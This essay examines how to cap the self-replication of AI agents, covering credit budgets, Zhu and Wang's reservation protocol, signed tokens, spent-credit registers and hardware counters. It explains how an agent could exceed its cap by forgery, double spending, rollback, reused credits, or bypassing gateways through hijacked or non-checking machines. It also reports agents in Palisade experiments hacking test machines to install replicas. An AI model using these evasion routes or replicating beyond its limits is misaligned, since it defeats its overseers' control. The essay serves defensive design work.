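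The record of a parent's balance has to survive a crash. Suppose a parent with 20 credits uses one to create a child and gives the child nine, but crashes before saving its new balance of ten to disk. If the system restarts the parent from the old record, the parent has 20 credits again while the child still has nine. Saving the new balance before starting the child avoids this. If the parent crashes between those two steps, the ten credits are lost, but none are duplicated.

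## Refunds, and how to tell that every copy has ended

Losing credits in a crash keeps a family within its cap, but the issuer can then no longer use refunds to tell that every copy has ended. Refunds show this if every running copy must hold at least one credit and returns its credits only when it ends, because no copy can still be running once the issuer has all the credits back. A hop limit provides no such check, because a copy that ends has nothing to return and the issuer has no record of how many copies to wait for.

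The issuer can conclude that every copy has ended when all credits are returned, but only if births don't use up credits. If they do, a copy with none left can still be running after the issuer has collected all the rest. In the customer-support system with 20 returnable places and 1,000 permissions, only the places can show that every copy has ended.

An issuer may need to be sure that every copy has ended before it deletes their shared files or reports that a job is complete. Asking each copy in turn isn't enough. Suppose copy A is idle when the issuer asks. Copy B then sends A a new task and becomes idle before the issuer asks B. Both truthfully reported being idle, but A is working again. The problem of establishing that all the work has ended is called *termination detection*.

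### Collecting the credit back

One solution comes from Mattern (1989), in *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery*, and Huang independently published a very similar one the same year. One process, the controller, starts with a credit of 1. The basic method has four rules:

1. A process that sends a task keeps half of its credit and sends the other half with the message.
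2. A process that receives a task adds the credit to whatever it already has.
3. A process that runs out of work sends all its credit to the controller.
4. When the controller has a credit of 1 again, it announces that the work has ended.

An idle process can start working again if it receives another task. In the example below, this happens to A:

| Event | Controller | A | B | In undelivered tasks |
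| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | – | – | – |
| The controller sends A a task | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| A receives it | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| A sends B a task | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 |
| A finishes and returns its credit | 3/4 | – | – | 1/4 |
| B receives its task | 3/4 | – | 1/4 | – |
| B sends A another task | 3/4 | – | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B finishes and returns its credit | 7/8 | – | – | 1/8 |
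| A receives the task | 7/8 | 1/8 | – | – |
| A finishes and returns its credit | 1 | – | – | – |

After A finishes for the first time, the controller keeps waiting because the undelivered task carries a credit of 1/4. Neither A nor B is working at that point, so someone who checked only the processes would think the job was over.

Every row adds up to 1, and every working process and undelivered task has some of the credit, so if the controller has all of it, no work is left. The controller may announce the end late, because returned credit takes time to arrive, but it can't announce it early.

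Mattern's method also needs few extra messages. An older method by Dijkstra and Scholten uses one control message for every task. If A sends B 100 tasks while B is busy, the older method uses 100 control messages, whereas under Mattern's method B returns all its credit in a single message when it finishes.

The credit can be halved forever, so this method detects the end of a family without limiting the family's size. It also needs exact arithmetic. Suppose the controller stores its total as a standard 64-bit floating-point number and has recovered all but 1/2^54 of the credit. The total rounds up to 1, so the controller announces the end while a process is still working. Using whole credits and requiring every copy to keep at least one avoids both problems.

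If a process crashes and its credit disappears, the controller waits forever. That is safer than a false announcement, but it doesn't help someone waiting for the result. The problem is harder if crashed processes can restart, because the controller may be wrong to treat one as finished but may wait forever for it to restart. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal proved in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* that the problem has no solution in general when processes can crash and recover and messages can take any length of time. They found conditions for solving a weaker version, in which the detector may make a finite number of mistakes. Mittal, Phaneesh and Freiling (2009) identified two conditions under which safe detection is possible.

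### A pointer with a weight of 64

Computers use similar accounts to determine when they can free memory. A program finds a stored object through a *pointer*, a record of the object's location. In *reference counting*, the object's owner counts the pointers to it and frees the memory when the count reaches zero.

This can go wrong when the pointers are on different machines. Suppose machine X has the only pointer to an object. It sends a copy of the pointer to machine Y and tells the owner to add one to the count, then deletes its own pointer and tells the owner to subtract one. *Distributed Reference Counting* explains that these messages may arrive in the wrong order. If the subtraction arrives first, the count falls to zero and the owner deletes an object that Y still needs.

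*Weighted reference counting* removes the need for the first message. Watson (1987), in *Garbage collection in a computer system*, a patent application, gives each pointer a weight. When a program copies a pointer, the old and new pointers get weights that add up to the old one's previous weight. Bevan published the same idea independently in 1987, as did Watson in a paper with a second Watson. If the first pointer has a weight of 64, the accounts might develop like this:

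| Event | X's pointer | Y's pointer | Z's pointer | Weight the owner has recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X creates the object | 64 | – | – | 64 |
| X copies its pointer to Y | 32 | 32 | – | 64 |
| Y copies its pointer to Z | 32 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| X deletes its pointer | – | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Z deletes its pointer | – | 16 | – | 16 |
| Y deletes its pointer | – | – | – | 0 |

The owner receives messages only about deletions, and these can arrive in any order, because the recorded weight reaches zero only after all 64 units have come back. Repeated messages are still dangerous, because if the owner subtracted X's 32 twice, the recorded weight would reach zero while Y and Z still had pointers. Lost messages and crashed machines can keep the weight above zero after every pointer is gone. *Strategies for Distributed Garbage Collection* points out that under ordinary reference counting,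 an object is never collected if a process that refers to it dies. Weights don't fix this, because the dead process never returns its share.

After six halvings, a pointer's weight has fallen from 64 to 1, which can't be divided into two whole weights. There are two common remedies. The program can request more weight from the owner, which adds the same amount to its record, but this means sending a message and waiting for the reply. The program can also create a small intermediate object that holds the pointer of weight 1. New pointers then lead to this object and share a fresh weight of 64. This avoids the message but makes every later use of the data slower, because the program has to follow two pointers.

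A budget for births can't use the second remedy. In memory management, weights only have to show whether any pointers remain, so creating 64 more locally does no harm. But if a copy with one credit could create 64 new credits for its descendants, the budget would no longer limit anything. The first remedy is safe for a budget only if the issuer intends to raise the cap or takes the extra credits from a reserve.

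### No waiting time is long enough

A missing credit leaves the issuer waiting, and the obvious response is to set a time limit. If a child has been silent for an hour, its parent assumes that it has ended and takes back its credits. But suppose the child had five credits and last made contact at noon. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | The child crashed at noon | The connection failed at noon |
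| --- | --- | --- |
| What the parent receives before noon | normal messages | normal messages |
| What the parent receives from noon to 1 pm | nothing | nothing |
| What the child does after noon | nothing | starts up to five copies |
| Is a refund at 1 pm safe? | yes | no |

Up to 1 pm the parent has the same information in both cases, so a rule that gives a refund in the first also gives one in the second. In the second case, five credits can then allow ten births. A limit of one day fails in the same way if the connection is down for slightly longer. Zhu and Wang write that no timeout value resolves the information gap. The argument resembles the earlier one about two branches that can't communicate, but here it applies to credits that already have an owner.

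The parent can repeat the mistake if it gives the five credits to a replacement and loses contact with that one too. Each mistaken refund allows up to five more births, so a family with an unreliable connection has no fixed cap on births.

Time limits work if the child is certain to stop at a known moment. Suppose its machine shuts it down at 1 pm and its clock is never more than a minute slow. A parent with an accurate clock can then safely take back unspent credits at 1:01. Computer scientists call this time-limited permission a *lease*. A lease depends on both the clock and the shutdown working, and it doesn't cancel requests the child has already sent. An order for a new server sent one second before the deadline may still go through afterwards.

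### Three payments from a budget of two

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to handle delayed requests like this one. Their examples are payments, messages and changes to live systems, but starting a copy on a rented server raises the same difficulty, because the request can succeed even if the reply never arrives.

In Zhu and Wang's main example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and gives one unit of permission to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The table compares a system that refunds the unit after a timeout with one that doesn't.

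| Event | Units left, with refund | Payments, with refund | Units left, no refund | Payments, no refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its request and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The timeout passes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B asks for another unit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A's delayed payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

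With the refund, B gets A's unit and makes a second payment, although the shares never add up to more than two.

The protocol avoids the third payment by keeping the unit charged for as long as the outcome is uncertain. Its accounts use the six categories described earlier:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + used + forfeited = issued

Trusted software keeps these accounts, since the agent itself might be confused or malicious. Each action goes through the following steps:

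1. The software moves enough credit for the action's maximum cost from available to reserved, and saves a description of the action.
2. Before anything is sent, it moves the credit from reserved to uncertain and saves a signed permit for the action.
3. It sends the request to a gateway, which checks the permit and accepts each request at most once.
4. When a genuine receipt arrives, the actual cost moves to used and the rest becomes available again.

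Suppose a worker reserves 1,000 cents and three calls to an outside service. The receipt shows a cost of 730 cents and one call, so 270 cents and two calls become available again. If the same receipt arrives twice, the second has no effect. If another receipt for the same action gives a different cost, the software rejects it and flags it for investigation.

Saving the record before sending the request serves the same purpose as saving a parent's balance before starting a child. A crash between steps 2 and 3 may waste credit, but it can't leave a real payment uncharged.

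Reserved and uncertain credit could share a category without changing the total, but after a crash the system couldn't tell which credit it could release immediately. If the records prove that a request was never cleared for sending, the software can release its reserved credit immediately, but it can't do that with uncertain credit. A routine cleanup job that released all pending credit would repeat the mistake of the timeout refund.

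Uncertain credit can be resolved in only three ways. A receipt can show how much credit the action used. The gateway can certify that it never accepted the request and never will, in which case all the credit becomes available again. Or an administrator can declare the credit forfeited, and it stays forfeited even if a receipt turns up later.

### Shutting out an old worker

A worker that stops responding may reconnect after the system has replaced it. To prevent the old worker from using reissued credit, Zhu and Wang give each holding of credits a generation number. Suppose a worker in generation 17 stops responding. The controller raises the number to 18 and has every gateway reject new requests from generation 17. If the old worker reconnects and repeats a request that the gateway accepted earlier, the gateway returns the recorded result without acting again.

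The old worker's credits aren't yet safe to reissue, because a request that the gateway accepted just before the change may still go through. The controller must first settle everything generation 17 left unfinished. Every transfer of credits must have been accepted or cancelled, and every action must have a receipt, a certificate that it never happened, or a decision to forfeit its credit. The controller then moves only the credits that are still available to generation 18.

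The gateway has to do the check. If only the controller's database records the new number, a cut-off worker with a password for a server-rental company can keep renting servers.

The new number prevents the old worker from starting more copies through the gateway, but it doesn't end copies already running.

### Four conditions, each of them necessary

Outside spending can exceed the budget even when the accounts inside the system are accurate. Zhu and Wang identify four conditions that must all hold to prevent this. For each one, they describe how a single unit can go wrong if only that condition fails.

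| Condition | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| Each credit has only one owner | Two branches reserve the same unit under different request numbers, and both make a payment |
| Each reservation covers only one action | The receiver acts twice on one valid request, but the accounts list one action |
| The receipt shows the full cost | An action costs one unit but its receipt says zero, so the unit appears unused |
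| Gateways shut out the old generation before its credits are reissued | The gateway accepts an old request after a new worker has received the unit, and both workers' actions go through |

These examples show why combining standard safeguards may not be enough. Numbering requests prevents the receiver from carrying out the same one twice, but two different requests can still use the same credit. Giving each credit one owner prevents that, but doesn't help if the receipt is wrong. Khan's simulated provider, which reported only a fifth of its charges, broke the third condition.

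The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The software must also save its records before it sends a request, and every protected action must go through the gateway. The gateway requirement may be the hardest to meet. An agent that finds a password in a configuration file can use it to spend money that the accounts don't record, so the accounts will still balance.

### What the tests covered

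Zhu and Wang support the protocol with mathematical proofs and two kinds of test. The first was *bounded model checking*, in which a program explores every sequence of events in a small version of the system. With two units of credit, two workers and two generations, the checker reached 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they deliberately allowed refunds after a timeout, the checker soon found an unsafe refund.

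The authors acknowledge that this test can't confirm the first of the four conditions, because the model gives each unit exactly one location by design and so can't represent a duplicated credit. A second model can represent duplicates, but it has only 21 states. Checking it revealed no fault in the correct protocol, but when the authors weakened the checks for merging branches, four credits became eight. The main evidence that the protocol never duplicates a credit is the proof, which covers systems of any size but relies on a long list of assumptions.

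The second test used working software. One program kept the accounts and another acted as the gateway, each with its own database. The ten scenarios included nine forced crashes, at points such as just before and just after a program saved a reservation. They also included a lost reply, a request from an old generation, and a payment that went through after the generation had changed. A separate checker found no violation in any scenario, and it did detect the fault in a version that refunded credit after a timeout.

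That is good evidence that the prototype recovers correctly from those crashes. It is weaker evidence about a full system of agents, because the prototype didn't transfer credits between separate databases or merge branches. The tests used scripted events instead of AI models and involved no outside payment company. Nobody has reported using the protocol in production. The authors work for Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents, and they haven't released the test software, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests.

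### Credit that never comes back

This safety may leave some credit permanently unusable. If the gateway never provides a receipt or a certificate, the credit stays uncertain until somebody forfeits it, and nobody can use it before or after that.

How often this happens depends largely on the service that carries out the action. Zhu and Wang distinguish three kinds. The best lets the system look up any request and can shut out old generations, so most uncertainty can be resolved once the connection returns. The second issues receipts but can't confirm that a request failed, so a missing receipt may lock up credit permanently. With the weakest, the only evidence is the agent's own report, so the internal accounts can add up without establishing what the agent actually spent.

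A malicious worker can also lock up credit by starting actions and never completing them. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much credit any one child can reserve. Smaller shares, like the small lots described earlier, also leave less credit stuck when a child simply stops responding.

Lost credit is a bigger problem for a limit on living copies than for a limit on total births. Suppose a system with 1,000 birth credits orders 1,000 copies, and one order in 200 gets no reply. About five credits are in doubt, but if those copies did start, the credits were used correctly. Now suppose a system has 20 places for living copies, each returned when its copy ends. If it loses one place a week because a copy stops responding, it can't start any new copies after 20 weeks.

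The issuer could create a new place each time one is lost, but every silent helper might still be running. After five replacements, the system could have 25 running helpers instead of 20. If the issuer controls the machine a silent helper was running on, it can recover the place safely by shutting that machine down.

Forfeiting a place also affects termination detection. If an issuer has 19 of its 20 places back and has forfeited the other, one helper may still be running, so the accounts must keep forfeited places separate from returned ones. Otherwise the issuer will count 20, conclude that every helper has finished, and perhaps delete files that the last one is still using.

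## Credits held by the agent they restrain

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, trusted software keeps the credits and the agent can only request to use them. An agent could instead carry its credits in its own memory and reproduce on any machine that accepts them, with no connection to the issuer. This works if the agent follows the rules, but an agent that tries to exceed its budget of births has three ways to do so.

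Suppose the agent holds three credits. Each has a serial number and the issuer's *digital signature*, a code that only the issuer's private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. To reproduce, the agent presents a credit to a *host*, a machine that can start copies.

- In *forgery*, the agent invents a fourth credit or changes a 3 to a 300.
- In *double spending*, it presents the same credit to two hosts.
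- In *rollback*, it spends its credits and then returns to an earlier saved state in which they are unspent.

Checking the signature detects forgery, because the issuer never signed the fourth credit or the 300. It doesn't detect double spending or rollback, because every credit the hosts receive is genuine. Copying a balance by accident has the same effect, but fixing the program prevents only accidental copying, not deliberate copying.

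Rollback is especially hard to prevent from inside the agent. The agent never holds two copies of a credit at once, so rollback doesn't break Khan's rule against using a value twice. If the agent keeps a list of the credits it has spent, rollback also restores that list to its earlier state.

Even the protection against forgery depends on who has the signing key. AI Replication Sandbox's *Threat Model & Limitations* describes a simulator for testing replication rules. The simulator signs each worker's permit with a single secret key, and anyone who obtains that key can forge more permits. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, makes a similar objection to macaroons, an older token design in which every checker needs the secret and so could forge tokens. With public-key signatures, a host can check credits without being able to create them.

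### Why a host can't recognise a spent credit

The difficulty with double spending and rollback comes from four premises:

1. A credit is data that the agent holds.
2. The agent can copy its data.
3. A copy of a signed credit has the same valid signature.
4. The host has no record of earlier uses and can't contact anyone who does.

A credit therefore looks the same to the host on its first use and on every later one, so a host that accepts honest first uses must also accept repeats. Rejecting requests at random doesn't help, because a host that rejects half of all requests rejects half the honest ones and still accepts half the repeats.

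The conclusion holds only if all four premises do, so each suggests a possible remedy.

The issuer could keep the balance and give the agent only an account number, instead of letting the agent hold credits as data. The agent would then gain nothing by copying the number, but every host would have to ask the issuer before starting a copy of the agent.

Stopping the agent from copying its data is harder. The agent can copy anything in ordinary memory or on disk, and whoever controls the machine can restore an older version of either. The agent can't copy a count stored inside a chip that can lower the number but can't duplicate or reset it.

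A designer can limit the reuse of copied signatures by making each use different. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), the agent signs each request with its own private key, and the signature covers the time and the exact action requested. A host accepts a timestamp only if it is within about 30 seconds of its own clock, so someone who intercepts a request has about a minute to reuse it. This protects the agent against thieves but doesn't protect the issuer against the agent, which has the key and can sign a new request for every host.

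It would help more if the issuer tied each credit to one host. If credit 1 is valid only at host A, then A needs a list of the credits it has accepted, but it doesn't need to contact anyone. However, the issuer has to choose the hosts in advance, and a credit goes unused if its host turns out to be full. This scheme also divides a budget, but among hosts instead of branches.

The last premise requires hosts to remember used credits and share those records. A host that relies on its own memory detects a reused credit only if the agent returns to that host. With 50 such hosts, an agent can use one credit for 50 births, one at each host. An expiry date on the credit shortens the time available for those births but doesn't reduce their number.

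All of these remedies keep the record of what the agent has spent somewhere the agent can't change it.

### A hop limit needs no record of use

Suppose an agent with a hop limit of 1 shows the same token to 50 hosts. It gets 50 children, each with a limit of 0, and the rule allows that. If the agent has one credit instead, the same 50 requests should produce only one child. The hosts can't tell a first use from a repeat in either case, but this matters only for credits, because enforcing a hop limit only requires them to stop the agent from raising it.

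They can do this offline with a *hash chain*. A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. It is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The issuer picks a secret number s and gives it to a root with a hop limit of 2:

| Copy | Hop limit | Value it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | 2 | s |
| Child | 1 | H(s) |
| Grandchild | 0 | H(H(s)) |

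The issuer signs and publishes the last value. If a copy claims to have k hops left, the host applies H to the copy's value k times and checks that the result matches the published one. The child can calculate the grandchild's value but can't work backwards to s and claim a limit of 2.

A hash chain stops a copy from raising its limit, but it doesn't make a parent lower the limit it passes on. The root could give its child s instead of H(s), and the child would then have two hops, the same as the root. Signatures can partly prevent this. Each new copy gets its own key, and its parent signs a statement that names the key and gives the lower limit. The host checks the statements back to the root, and the copy proves that it holds the named key by signing its request.

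An agent that copies itself by duplicating its memory also gives the child its private key, so the child can pass for its parent. Hosts would then find a permitted number of generations in every chain of signatures, even if the real family were much deeper. Offline checks therefore limit depth only if something other than the parent creates each child's key and keeps the parent's key away from the child. An expiry date on the root's token limits the damage if this fails.

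The hop limit on generations is the only part of the scheme that hosts can check offline. They can't check a cap on the number of children per copy this way. A host can't tell from a token whether its holder has already had its fifth child, because the holder may have used the same token elsewhere.

### Tokens that narrow authority without using it up

In June 2026, Niyikiza submitted an individual draft to the IETF proposing tokens for AI agents that pass tasks to one another. A token lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. An agent can make a token with narrower permissions for a helper without contacting the issuer, and a host can check the whole chain of tokens with only the root issuer's public key.

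The tokens include a hop limit, since each records its own depth and the maximum depth allowed. A derived token's depth must be exactly one more than its parent's, and the maximum can fall but never rise. A token at depth 1 with a maximum of 3 therefore allows at most two more hops. A derived token can't outlast its parent, and it contains a hash of the parent token, so its holder can't attach it to a different chain.

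Niyikiza notes that delegation may branch, but that a host checks each request against a single path from the root. A SIP proxy looking for loops is also limited to a single path. If a token authorizes a tool that starts agents, the token's holder can use the tool a thousand times and every request will pass. Niyikiza acknowledges that the draft doesn't restrict how many times an agent makes an authorized request, and leaves this to rate limits and monitoring.

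For actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, the draft does require hosts to record the unique identifier of each signed request they accept. But it doesn't define where hosts store this record or how several hosts keep it consistent, which are the hard parts of preventing double spending. Even a perfect record would catch only repeated requests. An agent can attach a new request identifier to an old credit, so to limit births, hosts would have to record the credit being spent.

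Prakash's *AIP*, or Agent Identity Protocol, has both depth limits and budgets, but each budget is a ceiling on an individual token rather than a balance. Prakash says the software running the agents has to enforce the total. In one example, a person authorizes an orchestrating agent to spend up to 500 cents, and the orchestrator gives a specialist a token for up to 100. If it gave the same token to ten specialists, they could spend 1,000 cents in total without any of them exceeding its own limit. At the end of a task, an agent can add a signed record of what it spent, but by default the record is self-reported.

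AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. The tests repeated six attacks 100 times each, so the result is closer to six successes than to 600. The attacks included altered tokens and attempts to delegate beyond the maximum depth. An ordinary signed token failed to stop the depth violations because it has no field for depth. The tests are reasonable evidence that AIP prevents forgery, but not that it prevents double spending, because none of the attacks involved reusing a valid, unexpired token or handing out more in total than the budget allows. Prakash leaves both problems to other parts of the system.

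Other proposals divide the work in much the same way. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft, specifies offline checks of authority, depth and expiry, all of which a host can read from a single chain. *AgentCap* (2026) adds a check that nobody has revoked any token in the chain, for which a host needs current information from outside. *Bounded Agents* (2026) says existing delegation methods lack "authorization state that depends on what the delegate has already done", of which a balance is about the simplest example.

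Zhu and Wang conclude that narrowing authority offline can't settle who owns a credit. That takes a record outside the agent, and designers have several places to put one:

| Remedy | Where the record is | Contact needed at each birth | Extra births possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online register | with the issuer | yes | none, if every host checks |
| Tamper-resistant counter | in a chip on the agent's machine | no | none, until somebody breaks a chip |
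| Gateway | in the gateway | yes | none through the gateway, no limit around it |
| Detection afterwards | with the hosts that accepted credits | no | no fixed limit |

### Electronic cash and the register of spent coins

Designers of digital money met this problem in the 1980s. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990) asked in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* what would prevent someone from copying an electronic coin and spending the copies at different shops. Paper money avoids the problem because exact copies are hard to make.

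In the online version of electronic cash, Alice's bank takes a dollar from her account and signs a coin without seeing its number, so it can't later link the coin to her. When Alice pays Bob, he immediately calls the bank to check that nobody has already deposited the coin. Anyone can verify the signature, but only the bank's list of deposited coins shows whether the coin has already been spent.

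The same method works for births. A host sends the credit's serial number to a register, which checks that it is unused and marks it as spent in a single step. If 50 hosts submit the same credit, only one gets permission. Rolling back the agent's memory doesn't make a spent credit usable again, because the register doesn't roll back with it. But the register itself must be protected from rollback. If an operator restores it from yesterday's backup, every credit spent since then becomes valid again.

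Unlike a shared counter, a register lets parents pass credits to their children offline, since only spending a credit requires contacting the register. The register keeps the family within its total budget but doesn't protect each copy's share. A parent can give credit 1 to its child, keep a duplicate and spend it before the child does. When the child tries to spend its credit, the register rejects it, even though the child followed the rules.

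If credits expire, the register can delete old serial numbers, so it doesn't grow forever. The register also doesn't have to be one trusted computer. *Combating Double-Spending Using Cooperative P2P Systems* proposes distributed electronic cash that detects double spending in real time without a trusted online third party or tamper-proof hardware. But the record is still outside the spender's control, and checking it still takes communication.

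Chaum and colleagues called online clearing "rather expensive" because the shop has to contact the bank for every payment. Births are much less frequent than payments, so this objection is weaker for them. But a register, like a shared counter, can't approve a birth when the connection is broken.

### Counters the agent can't turn back

A tamper-resistant chip can hold the count on the agent's own machine, so that it can reproduce without a connection to the issuer. One way to do this has three steps:

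1. The agent asks the chip for permission to start a particular copy on a particular host.
2. The chip lowers its counter by one and then signs a permit naming that copy and host.
3. The host checks the permit and records its number before starting the copy.

The host needs the record because a permit is data too, so the agent could copy it and present it twice. But each permit names one host, so hosts don't have to compare their records.

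Chips have little storage, so larger accounts may have to stay on an ordinary disk. The chip can still detect rollback if it keeps a counter that rises with every change and signs each saved version together with the counter's value. If the counter is at 44 and someone restores the version marked 41, the chip rejects it. A crash between raising the counter and saving the new version can make the accounts unusable, which loses credits but can't create any.

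This remedy works only if nobody can reset the counter or extract the chip's key. It also needs a suitable chip on every machine where a copy holds credits, and a safe way to move credits between chips. The greatest risk is that one extracted key could sign any number of permits, which every host that trusts the chip would accept. The documentation for AI Replication Sandbox suggests storing the signing key in hardware in real deployments. That would make forgery harder, but it wouldn't prevent double spending unless the hardware also kept count.

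### A gateway that alone can start copies

The agent doesn't need to hold credits if only a gateway can start copies of it, which is roughly how Codex and Claude Code work. The agent then has nothing to forge or duplicate, and restoring its earlier memory doesn't change the gateway's count.

A returning agent may still try to repeat old requests. Zhu and Wang's generation numbers let a gateway reject an agent restored from a state saved before the generation last changed. The number stays the same within a generation, so the gateway must also record individual requests and the credits they used.

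All of this depends on the agent having no other way to start copies, as Zhu and Wang's proofs assume. AI Replication Sandbox shows that a signed permit does not guarantee enforcement. Its controller checks depth, quotas and waiting times, but the workers run in the same process as the controller and could bypass it. Nothing enforces its written restrictions on network access.

The controller also keeps its list of active workers only in memory, so a crash erases it. In a real deployment with workers on separate machines, the restarted controller could allow a full quota of new workers while the old ones were still running. This is the gateway's equivalent of rollback, and it could happen without any action by the agent.

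A gateway between two systems can also remove limits that other machines rely on. Sparks and colleagues warned that designers of telephone border devices might delete the hop limit, the breadth limit and the record of the route, and rely on their own devices to detect attacks. A gateway between agent systems could cause the same problem if it accepted a copy with one credit left and registered it on the other side as a new root with a full budget. To keep the cap, the gateway has to carry over the remaining credits or deduct the new root's budget from the old root's.

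### Catching the culprit afterwards

If hosts have to work offline, the issuer can let double spending happen and identify the culprit later. Chaum and colleagues designed their main scheme to do this by hiding the spender's account number in the coin so that it is almost certainly revealed if the spender uses the same coin twice, but not if they use it once.

Alice splits her account number into two pieces that are useless separately. Suppose the number is 1011 in binary, and she picks the random number 0110. She compares the two digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither 0110 nor 1101 alone reveals the account number, but comparing them in the same way gives 1011 again.

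A coin contains many such pairs, each with a different random number. When Alice pays, the shop picks one piece from each pair at random, and Alice reveals it. If she spends the coin at two shops, they will probably pick different pieces from at least one pair, and the bank can then work out her account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that the two shops make all the same choices is about one in a million. Before signing a coin, the bank asks to see a random half of the pairs Alice has prepared, so she is unlikely to get away with a false account number.

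Finney's *Detecting Double Spending* explains that Alice stays anonymous if she spends each coin only once, but spending one twice reveals who she is.

Colluding shops could defeat the basic scheme. If a second shop sends the bank an exact copy of what the first received, the bank knows that somebody is lying but can't tell who, and it can't trace the coin to Alice. Chaum and colleagues therefore suggested giving each shop a fixed pattern of choices, different enough from every other shop's. The basic scheme also allowed the bank to frame Alice, so they added a version in which the proof depends on her digital signature.

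Most of this machinery protects Alice's privacy. A family of agents may not need privacy from its issuer, so a simpler method may be enough. Each time an agent uses a credit, it signs a statement naming the credit and the birth it was used for. Two signed statements that name different births for the same credit prove that the agent spent it twice.

### Too many packets and not enough numbers

*To lie or to comply* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2013) presents a related method that works even when no bank collects the records. The method is for delay-tolerant networks, where no central machine can watch a device's contacts and stop it from sending too many packets. Spray and Wait has the same weakness because its cap on copies relies on carriers reporting their credits honestly.

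In their scheme, each device may send only a certain number of packets in a given period. It counts its own packets and attaches a signed claim to each one, such as "this is my second packet". With a limit of three, the only permitted numbers are 1, 2 and 3. A device that sends a fourth packet has to reuse a number:

| Packet | Honest count | Number claimed | Consistent with earlier claims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
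| P | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Q | 2 | 2 | yes |
| R | 3 | 3 | yes |
| S | 4 | 2 | no, Q also has number 2 |

By the *pigeonhole principle*, four packets can't all have different numbers if only three numbers exist. The devices that receive packets keep the claims and compare them when they meet. If the devices carrying Q and S meet, they have proof that the sender broke its limit. A similar count for each packet limits how many times a device may pass it on.

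A device that exceeds its limit will always make contradictory claims, but the scheme does not guarantee that anyone will compare them. Li and colleagues analysed the probability of detection and tested the scheme in simulations based on traces of contacts between devices. How well it works in another system depends on how often the holders of conflicting claims exchange records.

A parent with ten credits would number its birth requests from 1 to 10, and each host would keep the signed request it received. Suppose a parent produces 20 offspring by using each number twice, always at different hosts, and an auditor later reads each host's records with a probability of one half. The auditor has a one-in-four chance of seeing both requests that share a given number. With ten such pairs, the chance of finding at least one reused number is about 94%. If the parent produces only one extra offspring,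 the chance is 25%, so this method detects large overruns much more reliably than small ones.

It also comes too late to enforce a strict cap. The delay matters more for self-copying agents than for packets because a surplus copy may keep reproducing, while a surplus packet takes up memory until a device deletes it. In Palisade Research's simulation, the population doubled every 53 minutes. At that rate, one extra copy would become more than 100 in six hours.

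Chaum and colleagues describe a version in which the bank, after detecting a double spender, can give shops a blacklist that exposes the spender's other coins. Hosts could likewise refuse every credit from an agent's root, if the list reaches them. But an agent that can easily get a new identity loses little when hosts reject the old one. *Combating Double-Spending Using Cooperative P2P Systems* treats real-time detection as critical when nobody can prosecute the spender, and software can't be prosecuted. Detection after the spending is therefore most useful when a person or company has registered the root and will have to pay for the surplus copies.

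### Machines that no gateway controls

The main objection to all these remedies is that a credit is only permission to reproduce. An agent that controls a machine, or has broken into one, can start a copy there without showing a credit. The registers, chips and signatures have no effect because the machine doesn't check them. In Palisade's experiments, agents did hack into test machines and install working replicas.

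I think the objection is correct, and none of these schemes can guarantee a cap on births across all the world's computers. But machines that refuse copies without valid credits reduce the space available to a family, which can determine whether it grows or dies out.

Suppose each copy would make two children on average if every machine accepted them. If 60% of machines refuse, and copies choose machines at random, the average falls to 0.8, which keeps the expected family to at most five copies. If only 40% refuse, the average is 1.2 and the family can keep growing. In general, to keep the expected family size finite, the share of machines that refuse has to exceed 1 − 1/m, where m is the average number of children per copy without any refusals. If each copy would make ten children on average, more than 90% of machines would need to refuse.

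This calculation favours the defenders, because an agent that can recognise which machines check credits could go straight to the others. Refusal would then limit how many machines the family can occupy, but might hardly slow its spread until the machines that don't check ran out. If 600 of 1,000 machines refuse, up to 400 remain available.

Refusal is most effective when agents depend on a service they can't easily replace. A helper that uses a commercial model through its provider can't work anywhere if the provider refuses its requests. A replica that carries its own model weights doesn't need the provider, but it needs a machine powerful enough to run them, and companies that rent out such machines could require a credit. Refusal helps least on hijacked machines, where ordinary computer security matters more than any budget.

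Few hosts seem ready to make such checks. Prakash cites a 2025 security scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. None of the servers authenticated the agents calling them. The protocol has since adopted an optional authorization system, so newer servers may do better. Hosts that are willing to check still lack a common credential to ask for. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard as of April 2026 let every server along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who granted it.

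Checking signatures is unlikely to take long enough to deter host operators. In Prakash's test with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and verifying tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds. That test ran on one machine and didn't include a shared record of spent credits, which would add at least one network request per birth. Operators at different companies would also have to agree on who keeps that record and whose credits they accept.
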